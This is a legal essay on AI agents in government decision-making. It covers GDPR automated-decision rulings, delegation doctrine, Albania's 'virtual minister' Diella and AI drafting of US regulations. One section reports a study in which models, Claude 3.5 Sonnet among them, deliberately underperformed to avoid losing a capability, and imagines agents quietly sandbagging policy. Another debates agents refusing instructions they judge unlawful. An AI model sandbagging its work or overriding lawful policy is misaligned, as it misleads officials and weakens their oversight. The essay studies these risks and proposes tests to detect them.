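The duty to give reasons applies even when a formula determines the result. The Court annulled a decision on how much a German bank owed to the EU's fund for failing banks because the reasoning was inadequate, as the Single Resolution Board acknowledged. Although the amount came from a prescribed calculation, the bank had to be able to check it.

### Article 22 and the score that counts as a decision

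Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 applies the same rule to EU institutions. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need the last exception.

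Unlike section 35a of the German Act, Article 22 does not distinguish between discretionary decisions and those with one right answer. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that the German distinction works, because programmers build interpretations and discretionary choices into most software.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court partly closed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, in which an official signs whatever the machine proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it had only prepared the decision and that the bank had made it.

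The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender responsible for the decision could not have explained the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Where a law authorises an exception, its safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

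*SCHUFA* concerned private lending, and the Court did not say how strongly an official must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. But its reasoning applies readily to government. If a benefits office refuses nearly everyone whom an AI agent marks as ineligible, the agent's marking determines the result even if an official signs the refusal.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation owed to a person subject to an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The company that made the assessment had to explain intelligibly which of her personal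 data it had used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

This is a demanding standard for a language model. An agency can rerun a claim with a lower income and see whether the answer changes, which is useful evidence. But rewording the claim may also change the answer, in which case the test is better evidence that the system is unreliable than of why it reached a decision.

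In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations where fully automated decisions are allowed. Authorisation by EU or national law would remain on the list, so a public authority would still need a legal basis with safeguards.

### Machines that change their criteria or decide alone

Three courts have gone beyond Article 22 and ruled on what kind of machine may decide and whether it may do so alone.

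*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022) concerned the screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. EU legislation required authorities to check passenger data against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that the word ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or the weight given to them, without human intervention or review. The authorities also had to learn from experience to reduce the number of innocent people the system flagged.

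Hofmann thinks the remark about self-learning may have been unnecessary to the outcome, and he does not read it as a ban on machine learning. He thinks it excludes systems that keep people from finding out which information the machine used, how it processed that information and by what criteria. His reading could allow a system that learns during development and then stays fixed while officials test and use it.

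The French Constitutional Council reached a similar result in decision 2018-765 DC. Senators had challenged a law that let the administration make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The Council upheld the law, partly because the administration had to tell people about the algorithm and reconsider a contested decision without relying on the algorithm alone. But the authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

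The senators had also argued that the administration would be abandoning its power to make rules. The Council disagreed because the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. This reasoning is close to that in *Meroni*, although the Council's decision was mostly about individual rights.

Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its rules on automated decisions in 2019, in disputes over teaching posts. Software had sent teachers far from home without regard to their stated preferences. The court held that people must be able to know how the algorithm works, that it must not discriminate, and that it must not be the only basis for a decision, so a human must be able to check, validate or overturn the result. The court also described the rule inside an algorithm as a general administrative rule, with full legal force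 even in mathematical form. Italian judges can therefore examine the rule itself, which partly makes up for the limits on what EU courts can do with code.

The Italian court was more permissive than the German legislature because it allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions too. It was stricter than the French Council about human involvement, which French law guarantees mainly to people who complain.

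These rulings are hard to apply to an AI agent built on a language model. The model usually stays the same between updates, so it may not be "self-learning" in the sense the judges meant. But an agent that keeps notes from earlier cases can change its practice even if the model does not change. Even a model that never changes may not have criteria that anyone set in advance, so an authority that says only that its agent is frozen has not shown that it chose the criteria, even though they are stable.

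### What each set of rules protects

Consent illustrates how the delegation rules differ from the individual's rights. The GDPR allows a person to agree to a fully automated decision about herself. She cannot agree on the public's behalf to let a software company set the conditions for an EU grant, because the legislature's authority is not hers to waive.

Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a farming company that loses its subsidy through an automated decision cannot rely on it. The *Meroni* doctrine also protects companies, and two steel companies brought the original case.

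Suppose an EU agency buys an AI agent whose supplier has decided how much debt counts as hardship. The agency tells claimants about the AI agent, explains each refusal clearly and has an official reconsider any case on request. The agency may well satisfy Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725, provided that a law authorises the automation. But if the legislature never set the hardship criteria and the agency never examined the supplier's, the agency has a serious problem under *Meroni*, because the policy is still the supplier's even when the agency explains it clearly.

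Conversely, if the legislature lays down a precise formula and the agency translates it into code that it fully controls, *Meroni* is satisfied because no discretion has been transferred. The agency still violates the claimant's rights if it refuses the claim without giving reasons or any way to reach a person.

Human review can correct one person's result, but an unlawful delegation affects every decision that depended on it, including decisions in people's favour.

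Both sets of rules require a sufficiently precise law. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limitation on a fundamental right to be "provided for by law". In a 2022 case about copyright filters on online platforms, the Court said that the need for clear safeguards is even greater when an automated process interferes with rights. Hofmann reads this as a built-in limit on delegation. For a benefit system, a single clause in a regulation could both set the limits of the agency's power and let claimants know what to expect.

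### The housing-benefit claim under EU law

If an EU fund paid the tenant's benefit, national authorities would usually distribute the money, and *Meroni* would not directly govern a national housing office's use of an agent. Whether the office could pass on its power would depend on the national constitution, while the GDPR and the general principles of EU law would protect the tenant. If an EU agency paid her directly, *Meroni*, Article 41 and Regulation 2018/1725 would apply.

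Farm subsidies offer a precedent for automated checks on EU money. A 2018 Commission regulation lets authorities monitor fields by satellite, and AI systems help analyse the images. Hofmann expects the regulation, not just the software, to set out how authorities balance farmers' rights against the search for fraud. The same expectation would apply to an agent that searches a tenant's payroll and tax records.

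In the direct case, the refusal under the formula raises little difficulty about delegation. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies much of its law, already automates most decisions on housing benefit, according to studies that Galetta and Hofmann cite. The agency would still need legislation authorising a fully automated refusal. If the income limit were €1,500 a month and the agent had counted €1,620, the letter should give both figures and say where the €1,620 came from. The tenant could then see that an error of more than €120 would change the result.

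The repayment order is more vulnerable. Even if the agent has calculated the debt correctly and the legislation leaves it no choice, Article 41 entitles the tenant to be heard before the agency takes a measure against her. The agent sent the order together with the refusal, so she had no chance to respond first. Later review by an official can reduce the harm, but the agency should have heard her before the order was sent.

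For the hardship supplement, the agency would need legislation more specific than a general power to help people in difficulty. The legislature might list the relevant circumstances, set a minimum income that must remain after rent, and require officials to decide cases outside the list. A court could then compare the agent's discretion to ESMA's, and the agent would not be left to decide what the supplement is for.

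The agency might try to avoid the problem by having the agent only score each tenant's hardship from 0 to 100, with an official signing the letter. In the United States, the official's approval would largely answer the nondelegation objection, even if she never read the file. Under *SCHUFA*, if officials refused almost everyone who scored below 40, a tenant could argue that the score was the decision. If the argument succeeded, the agency would need a law authorising automated refusals, even though an official had signed the letter.

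## Whether software can hold public office

A public office is a post created by law that outlasts its holder. Someone with the power to fill the post appoints the holder, who then owes duties, can lose the post and may be personally liable for abusing it. If a housing officer refuses a claim and then retires, the refusal still stands because she made it in her official capacity.

If an AI agent could hold an office in this sense, some difficulties in the national doctrines would disappear. The agent would have the appointment that Germany's personal strand of legitimation requires, and nobody would need to extend the *Carltona* principle to software, because the agent would be an official like any other.

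### Checking the elements

A legislature can create almost any post, so it could probably establish an "automated benefits adjudicator" by statute. It is harder to say who or what would hold the post. A human officer is one person, but an agent may run as 5,000 copies at once, and its supplier may replace the underlying model every few months. If the holder is a particular version of the model, every update needs a new appointment. If the holder is the system as a whole, the supplier can change the office-holder's judgement without a new appointment.

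Appointment is partly selection, and an authority can select software by testing and buying it. But a person selected for a post also accepts it, often under oath, and could have declined. That acceptance, which software does not give, is a large part of why it is fair to hold her to the duties later.

An agent is easier to remove from office than a person. A department can switch it off immediately, without a notice period or a claim for unfair dismissal, provided it still has staff who can do the work. But the threat of removal also gives officials who keep their jobs a reason to be careful. A developer might train an agent to act as though it feared replacement, but that would offer little reassurance.

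The remaining elements are duties and liability. A company has no body or conscience, yet it can own property, owe duties and pay damages. A legislature could treat software the same way and attach a fund to the agent that might well compensate a tenant whose claim the agent wrongly refused. But a company acts through directors and employees whom courts can punish, and its owners lose money when it does wrong. If an authority financed the agent's fund, taxpayers would bear the loss, and nobody who had shaped the decision would necessarily lose anything.

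### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest towards giving software an office, at least in its announcements. The software, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. By that September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government. Prime Minister Edi Rama then presented it as a cabinet member in charge of all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

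The legal documents did much less. On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj signed decree no. 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister and, in Article 2, made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual AI ministry called Diella (translation from Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*). The president's office said that the article gave the prime minister a specific function and that the president had so far appointed nobody else, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported.

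A second decree, no. 333, appointed the cabinet on 15 September. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* described the decrees as creating a virtual ministry under an AI minister. But the German broadcaster DW noted that Diella was not in the 16-member cabinet that Begaj approved. Rama had legally received an extra responsibility, but Diella had been given no legal role.

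Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the new cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted. Diella's avatar first addressed parliament during Rama's speaking time. Rama explained that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* reported that he later said "Diella does not make decisions" and that his government had not given it the responsibility to govern. A government web page nonetheless calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

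The promised control of tenders has been slow to arrive. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, explains that parliament had already amended the procurement law in 2024 to allow some uses of AI. AI may help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. It may also automatically freeze a tender after a complaint and unfreeze it later, which is the permitted use closest to a binding decision. The amendments do not say which institution is liable if something goes wrong. Brojka understood that AKSHI, the state's information-technology agency, would buy an AI system other than Diella for procurement, and she considered the Diella announcement close to public relations.

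At a press conference in 2026, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI-powered procurement system, that the World Bank had raised no objection, and that the government was ready to start building. According to the Albanian Government's transcript, he described Diella's main tasks in the future tense. It would gather companies' records from more than 40 public registries and help evaluate their offers, and anyone who objected could have the process reviewed manually. Rama also said that a central purchasing body had taken over tenders from the ministries, so the largest transfer of power over Albanian tenders he cited was from one group of officials to another.

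### The ruling on Diella

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They objected that an algorithm in the cabinet undermined the separation of powers and could not take responsibility for its choices, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*. They also argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a legal basis and had bypassed the constitution's safeguards for appointing ministers.

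The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), began with the principle, in line with the opposition's view, that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. But the Court found that it had no jurisdiction to annul the provisions, because they affected only Rama and laid down no general rule. It also found that the members of parliament were not a state body whose own powers were in dispute, and that it could not review Diella's eligibility as a minister because Diella was not a constitutional office-holder.

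The Court's full reasoning followed in November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the Court found that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, since it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The Court called it an instrument for processing data in procurement procedures. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

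The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* reported, so the government won the case. But the Court was closer to the sceptics on the substance, because it held that Albania has no AI minister. The ruling also means that nobody can use the rules for office-holders to challenge Diella, since it holds no office. A government could give software more and more of a minister's work while correctly saying that the software is not a minister. The Court's principle would forbid this, but somebody with standing would have to bring a case. A company that lost a tender could presumably challenge the award itself.

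Anti-corruption prosecutors investigating AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, had its director general and her deputy put under house arrest, according to Startmag, which cites the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. They suspect that officials steered contracts to favoured companies and used threats to exclude competitors. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open when Diella completed its first year in September 2026. The allegations concern people rather than Diella's output, but they suggest a weakness in Rama's promise. Even if software cannot take a bribe, the people who write its specifications or choose its data can, and the software may then serve their interests.

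In a separate case, the actress Anila Bisha is suing the government over its use of her face and voice for the virtual minister (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Bisha says she agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant, but the government disputes this.

### Officers of the United States

The US Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate "Officers of the United States" and the Senate to approve them. Congress may instead let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. The clause doesn't cover ordinary employees, so whether it applies to a position depends on whether the person holding it counts as an officer.

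*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned an in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He had fined an investment adviser $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Commission's staff had chosen the judge, but only the Commission itself could appoint an officer. The Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer because he held a continuing position established by law and exercised significant authority. He took testimony, ruled on evidence and could punish misconduct at hearings. The adviser therefore got a new hearing before a different, properly appointed judge.

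Neither part of this test mentions a human being. An agent that permanently runs hearings and decides cases would seem to have an officer's functions, and on that reading an agency's IT department could not install it without a proper appointment. But other provisions of the Constitution assume that officers are people, since they must swear an oath and the president must commission them. A court would more likely say that software cannot be an officer and then look for the human officer responsible for the decision. If it found none, the agency could hardly argue that it had avoided the clause by removing the person, because *Lucia* would make little sense if a judge needed a proper appointment but a program with the same powers could act without anyone being properly appointed.

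Most benefit caseworkers have too little authority to be officers, and their agency could argue that software doing the same work has no more authority than they do. That argument is right for each claim taken separately, but the Court has never had to decide whether a single agent that settles every claim in the country should be judged by its combined authority over all of them.

Before *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could cancel a patent, and nobody above them in the executive branch could reverse the decision. The Supreme Court held that inferior officers may not have such unreviewable power, so it let the director of the patent office, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, review their decisions. The ruling assumes that a superior can read a subordinate's reasons and judge them, but it formally requires only that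 the superior have the power to review decisions. An agency head who may reopen any of an AI agent's refusals would satisfy that requirement even if she never reopened one.

The latest ruling on removal is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without alleging inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, the only grounds the statute allowed. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over similar dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Court ruled 6–3 that the statute's limit on dismissal was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, the National Constitution Center reported.

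Chief Justice Roberts's majority relied on a "chain of dependence" that James Madison described in 1789, in which officers of every rank depend on the president and the president depends on the community. This chain resembles the German chain of legitimation but relies chiefly on the power to dismiss officials, while the German doctrine puts more weight on appointing and instructing them. The Court left open whether Congress may protect some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* it upheld an injunction against the removal of a Federal Reserve governor. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld such an injunction, the ABA Journal reported.

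In terms of control, an agent fits *Slaughter* almost perfectly, because the president can have it switched off for any reason or none. But Madison's officers depended on the president because they wanted to keep their posts, and an agent does not depend on anyone in that way. *Slaughter* also affects the human officials around the agent, because officers who are easier to dismiss risk more by refusing an order.

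### Germany's civil servants

Article 33(4) of the Basic Law requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the permanent exercise of sovereign powers to members of the public service who stand in a relationship of service and loyalty under public law. These are the *Beamte*, career civil servants who swear an oath to the constitution and may not strike. In return, the state normally employs them for life and pays them a pension. This arrangement should make officials reliable, and secure enough to apply the law when a superior or a politician would prefer otherwise.

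An AI agent can't make such a bargain. It has no career to secure, and it can't be loyal to the constitution in the article's sense, although its developer can train it to act consistently with the constitution. A defender would answer that the article concerns which people the state employs and was not meant to prohibit machines, and that civil servants who run an automated procedure still exercise the sovereign power themselves. That argument works for fixed rules, such as those governing traffic lights, but an agent with discretion does the part of the work that the constitution was meant to entrust to someone loyal and independent.

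The words "as a rule" allow exceptions. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted a law from the state of Hesse that let employees of hospital companies, who were not civil servants, take coercive measures against offenders in psychiatric detention. The companies were still publicly owned, and the Court said that exceptions need a justification beyond saving money. Lower costs alone would therefore be a poor argument for using an AI agent too. The phrase also suggests a limit on scale. An authority might justify automating a narrow class of decisions, but if agents took most decisions that impose burdens on people, their use would no longer be an exception.

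The article has limited practical force, because Germany also employs many public servants who are not *Beamte*, and lawyers disagree about how much of the work of paying benefits counts as sovereign. It applies most clearly to coercive acts, such as ordering a tenant to repay money.

### Why hierarchies need people who object

All these doctrines rely on officials to obey their superiors, within limits. If officials ignored a minister's lawful instructions, electing a new government might not change what the state did. But a statute outranks a minister's instruction, so an official who refuses an unlawful order is obeying parliament, not defying the voters.

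German law sets out how she must do this. Civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. If an official thinks an instruction is unlawful, she must promptly tell her immediate superior. If the superior insists, she must go to the next level up. If that person confirms the instruction, she must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. She can ask for the confirmation in writing. She must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if she can recognise that it would be an offence.

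The procedure is deliberately modest. The official usually loses the argument and complies, but she has made a more senior person consider the problem and accept responsibility for it. This makes it harder for anyone to claim later that nobody knew.

Britain's Civil Service Code is less detailed but similar in spirit. It requires civil servants to comply with the law and forbids them to mislead ministers. An official who believes an instruction conflicts with the Code can raise this within her department and then with the independent Civil Service Commission. If that fails and she still feels unable to carry out the instruction, she has to resign. Once ministers have decided on a policy, the Code expressly forbids officials to frustrate it by declining to take the action it requires.

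Open refusal does not always stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson and his deputy refused and resigned, but the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The two refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and the political reaction contributed to Nixon's resignation the following year.

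### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should have a similar limit on their obedience. An agent should be loyal to the person or body it acts for, but only within the law, and its developers should design it to refuse illegal actions. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever the people or bodies they act for wanted and might try to avoid detection.

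Earlier proposals would have translated particular laws into computer code, which works badly for phrases like "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so they propose training agents to comply with a broad body of existing law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would also impose duties on the agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. Their proposal would supply one element of an office, the holder's duties, but not the others.

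Their case is strongest about the people agents would replace. A ruler who wants to do something plainly illegal has always needed many people's help, such as clerks to find names and police officers to make arrests. Some of them may refuse, leak the plan or resign. Fully compliant agents would remove that obstacle. A government could order its agents to cancel the benefits of everyone who had signed a petition, and the letters might go out within an hour. These agents would appear to meet German constitutional standards for control very well, because every instruction from above would take effect immediately. But control is democratically valuable only if the person giving the instruction is also subject to the law.

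The main objection is that lawfulness is often disputed. If an agent refuses whenever it thinks an instruction is illegal, it replaces the minister's reading of the law with its own, which comes largely from a company's training. A cautious official who misreads a statute delays a few files, but an agent that makes the same mistake could stop a whole policy that voters had chosen. An agent that refused only after a court had ruled would avoid this problem but be of little use in an emergency.

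The German procedure offers a sensible middle course. An agent with doubts about an instruction could stop, state them and refer the instruction to a named official, then proceed if a more senior official confirmed it in writing. It would refuse outright only in clear cases, such as an order to commit a crime. This would give the agent much less power over policy than a general right of refusal, while leaving a record that a court or parliament could examine. The procedure would still depend on who controls the agent's training and settings. A government able to remove the agent's limits could do so before giving an illegal order, so someone outside its chain of command would need to be able to check that the limits were still there.

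### Disobedience that nobody notices

Openness is essential to all these arrangements, and experiments suggest that AI developers cannot take it for granted. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave six models multiplication problems, along with documents stating that a model which scored above 50% would have its arithmetic ability removed. Three of the six deliberately did worse. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 99% of the problems correctly when the documents gave it a reason to do well and 34% when they gave it a reason to do badly.

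Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even when its instructions set no particular goal. Meinke and colleagues attributed this to a goal of being helpful that the model had acquired in training. So training can lead a model to hold back its work even if nobody using it asked it to.

This was an artificial test of models that are now old, and the other three did not underperform in this way, so it does not show that agents in a benefits office are already sabotaging policies. But similar conduct in government would be a serious problem for any theory in which authority passes down through instructions. Suppose a minister tells her department to find tenants who are entitled to a hardship supplement but have never claimed it, and the agent finds 10 in every 100 when it could have found 16. She would probably conclude that the data were poor or that few such tenants existed. She might then abandon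 a policy that had never been properly tried, and she would give parliament an honest but false account of why it failed.

Human officials drag their feet too, which is presumably why the Civil Service Code forbids it. However, a department has many officials with different opinions, and some of them will usually do the work properly or report those who don't. If every copy of an agent shares the same reluctance, there may be no better-performing colleague to compare it with. The reluctance could also favour either side in politics, depending on which policies resemble something the model was trained to avoid.

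A department could look for the problem by giving an agent pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but serve different policies. For instance, officials could plant equal numbers of underpayments and overpayments in 1,000 files, then ask the agent to search the files for each. If the agent consistently found more of one kind, that would not prove reluctance, since the other kind may be harder to spot, but the minister would know that she could not treat the agent's results as a fair test of her policy.

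## AI drafting of laws and regulations

An AI agent is most likely to choose a minister's policy for her when it drafts rules. This is harder for her to notice than a failure to carry out her policy faithfully, which she can test for.

Legally, the body that adopts a text makes the decision and the drafter has no power, but in practice a draft contains many small decisions that the body never discusses. Suppose a statute gives housing benefit to tenants who earn less than $1,500 a month and leaves the details to an agency. A tenant earns $3,000 in March and $600 in each of the next two months. She gets nothing for March if the regulation counts each month separately, but qualifies for all three months if it averages her income, which comes to $1,400 a month. The draft also needs a default for tenants who do not send their payslips within 14 days, and perhaps an exception for those who were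 in hospital.

The head of the agency can change any of these clauses. But first she has to notice the clause in a 200-page draft, think of an alternative and ask her staff to rewrite everything that depends on it. If she is busy, she will probably read only a summary, which may not mention how the draft defines a month. The drafter's definition then becomes law because nobody reconsidered it.

Drafting does not always involve policy choices. If the agency had already decided to average income over three months, the drafter would only be putting that decision into words, and an official could easily check the result. As a rough test, if two competent drafters with the same instructions could write regulations that pay different people, the instructions left a policy choice to whoever writes the text. A good human drafter who finds such a gap asks the official what she wants. An AI agent told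 to produce a complete draft may fill the gap with something plausible. The official could tell it to list the gaps instead, but then she would have to make the decisions herself, which would take up some of the time she hoped to save.

People also find problems by writing. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, the lawyer Ascher (2026) quotes the legal scholar Bridget Dooling's warning that if you skip the writing, "it's easy to skip the thinking". An official may be more likely to think of tenants with irregular earnings when trying to define a month than when reading a fluent definition.

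Many of these choices are made in regulations, because a US statute can leave thousands of them to an agency and still contain the intelligible principle that courts require. Germany's essential-matters doctrine would keep at least the most important choices with parliament.

### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation regulates the safety of aircraft, pipelines and railways. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported on the demonstration the following month, drawing on internal records and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and justifies a planned rule. One employee recalled that Gemini's version seemed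 to lack the text of the rule.

According to people who attended, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. He reportedly called most of a rule's explanatory preamble "word salad". In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said "We're flooding the zone" and wanted rules that were "good enough".

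Some alarmed staff told ProPublica that writing rules takes expertise in the subject and in the existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One thought the job would become proofreading. The department also had fewer people to proofread, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

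The department did not respond to ProPublica, but its officials had told staff that complex regulations can take years and that AI could produce a proposal in minutes, with employees there to catch its errors. Speed matters, because people may die before a better safety rule is written. Much of a preamble is also routine, and nobody loses anything if software correctly summarises a regulation's history.

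But the share of the work that AI does is a poor measure of its influence. If the 10% or 20% left to staff included every choice about what the rule should do, the plan would be mostly harmless. The demonstration suggested that some of those choices would be left to Gemini, because it had only a few keywords and no settled policy to put into words.

### What happened during 2026

In April the U.S. Department of Transportation issued new procedures for its own rulemaking, in which it seems to value care over speed. *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires the department to disclose material information it relies on, including complaints from the public. A rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, or cause the loss of at least 75,000 jobs over five years, needs an additional public notice. Some commenters feared delay, but the department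 expected any delay to be minimal and thought better rules would outweigh it. The preamble does not mention AI.

The same procedures also create demand for fast drafting. For each significant new regulation, the department must identify at least 10 existing regulatory burdens to revoke. The extra steps for costly rules would probably not apply to many of these repeals, since a repeal usually reduces companies' costs.

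The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, addresses the staff's worries more directly. When employees use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This rules out issuing a regulation that nobody has checked, but it does not require the employee to have chosen the policy the document sets out. Someone could validate the housing-benefit draft as accurate and workable without asking why it counts each month separately.

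An employee told ProPublica in January that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was then unpublished. It is not publicly known whether the rule was ever published. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists several proposals from 2026, on subjects such as emergency medical kits on airliners and medical standards for people with diabetes. It does not show how staff wrote them, so the AI-drafted rule could be among them.

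Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) describes Dooling's argument that policy decisions are "human terrain" but that the law may be unable to keep them that way. Agencies do not acknowledge their use of AI in specific rulemakings, and readers cannot reliably detect it, so challengers do not know which rules to challenge. Courts also presume that officials have done their work properly unless evidence shows otherwise. Dooling argues that this secrecy may have been tolerable when people could assume that agencies wrote their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it.

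### Reasons that come after the choice

An authorised official who issues an AI-drafted rule probably satisfies the nondelegation doctrines. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must normally also publish its proposal, let anyone comment, respond to significant comments and explain its final rule. Courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case on that standard, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the Transportation Department itself. Its road-safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to rely almost entirely on automatic belts that people could detach, so the agency doubted that the requirement would do much good. The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags. The government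 therefore has to justify removing a rule as well as making one. Under the decision, a rule also fails if the agency's explanation "runs counter to the evidence", a passage quoted in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026).

A language model can easily write a preamble that appears to meet this standard, even for a choice made for other reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge the rule by its contents. If the published reasons are coherent and answer the main comments, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless it has some reason for suspicion.

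This prediction is plausible, and the approach has some merit. Agency heads often choose a direction and then have their lawyers write the justification. Jones and Ünel note that agencies essentially finish many rules before they invite comments. Few regulations would meet a standard that required the reasons to come before the decision.

But the Supreme Court does not accept every plausible explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Court thought he could lawfully add such a question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason was "contrived".

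This suggests that reasons written after a decision can be acceptable if the officials believe them and would have changed course if the reasons had turned out to be bad. Suppose an official asks AI for "the best justification for repealing the inspection rule." If she signs whatever it produces, the reasons played no part in her decision. They did play a part if she checks the evidence and drops the repeal because she finds it would cause more accidents.

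Courts can tell these situations apart only if somebody keeps a record. Under the department's AI policy, a system automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first transfer anything that counts as an official record. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to record their interactions with AI. Ascher recommends that officials who review a draft see the prompts behind it, so they can notice whether someone steered the model towards a preferred answer. A court would benefit from seeing the prompts for the same reason.

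Jones and Ünel suggest another precaution, which is to have AI offer three possible standards, with the advantages of each, and let officials choose one. This puts an agency on firmer legal ground than adopting a single proposal without further explanation. It helps, but officials still choose only among the options they are given. In *State Farm*, AI could have offered three kinds of automatic seatbelt and still left out airbags, the omission that made the repeal unlawful.

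Ascher goes further, arguing that an agency must independently confirm that a rule's reasoning is complete and reliable, though he admits no court has tested this claim. He says this could take about as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking. He would also avoid AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as much effort as finding it. For example, a lawyer can check a draft against one judgment but will struggle to confirm that it is consistent with all of them. Better models may make fewer factual errors, but an omitted alternative will still be hard to spot in a well-written draft.

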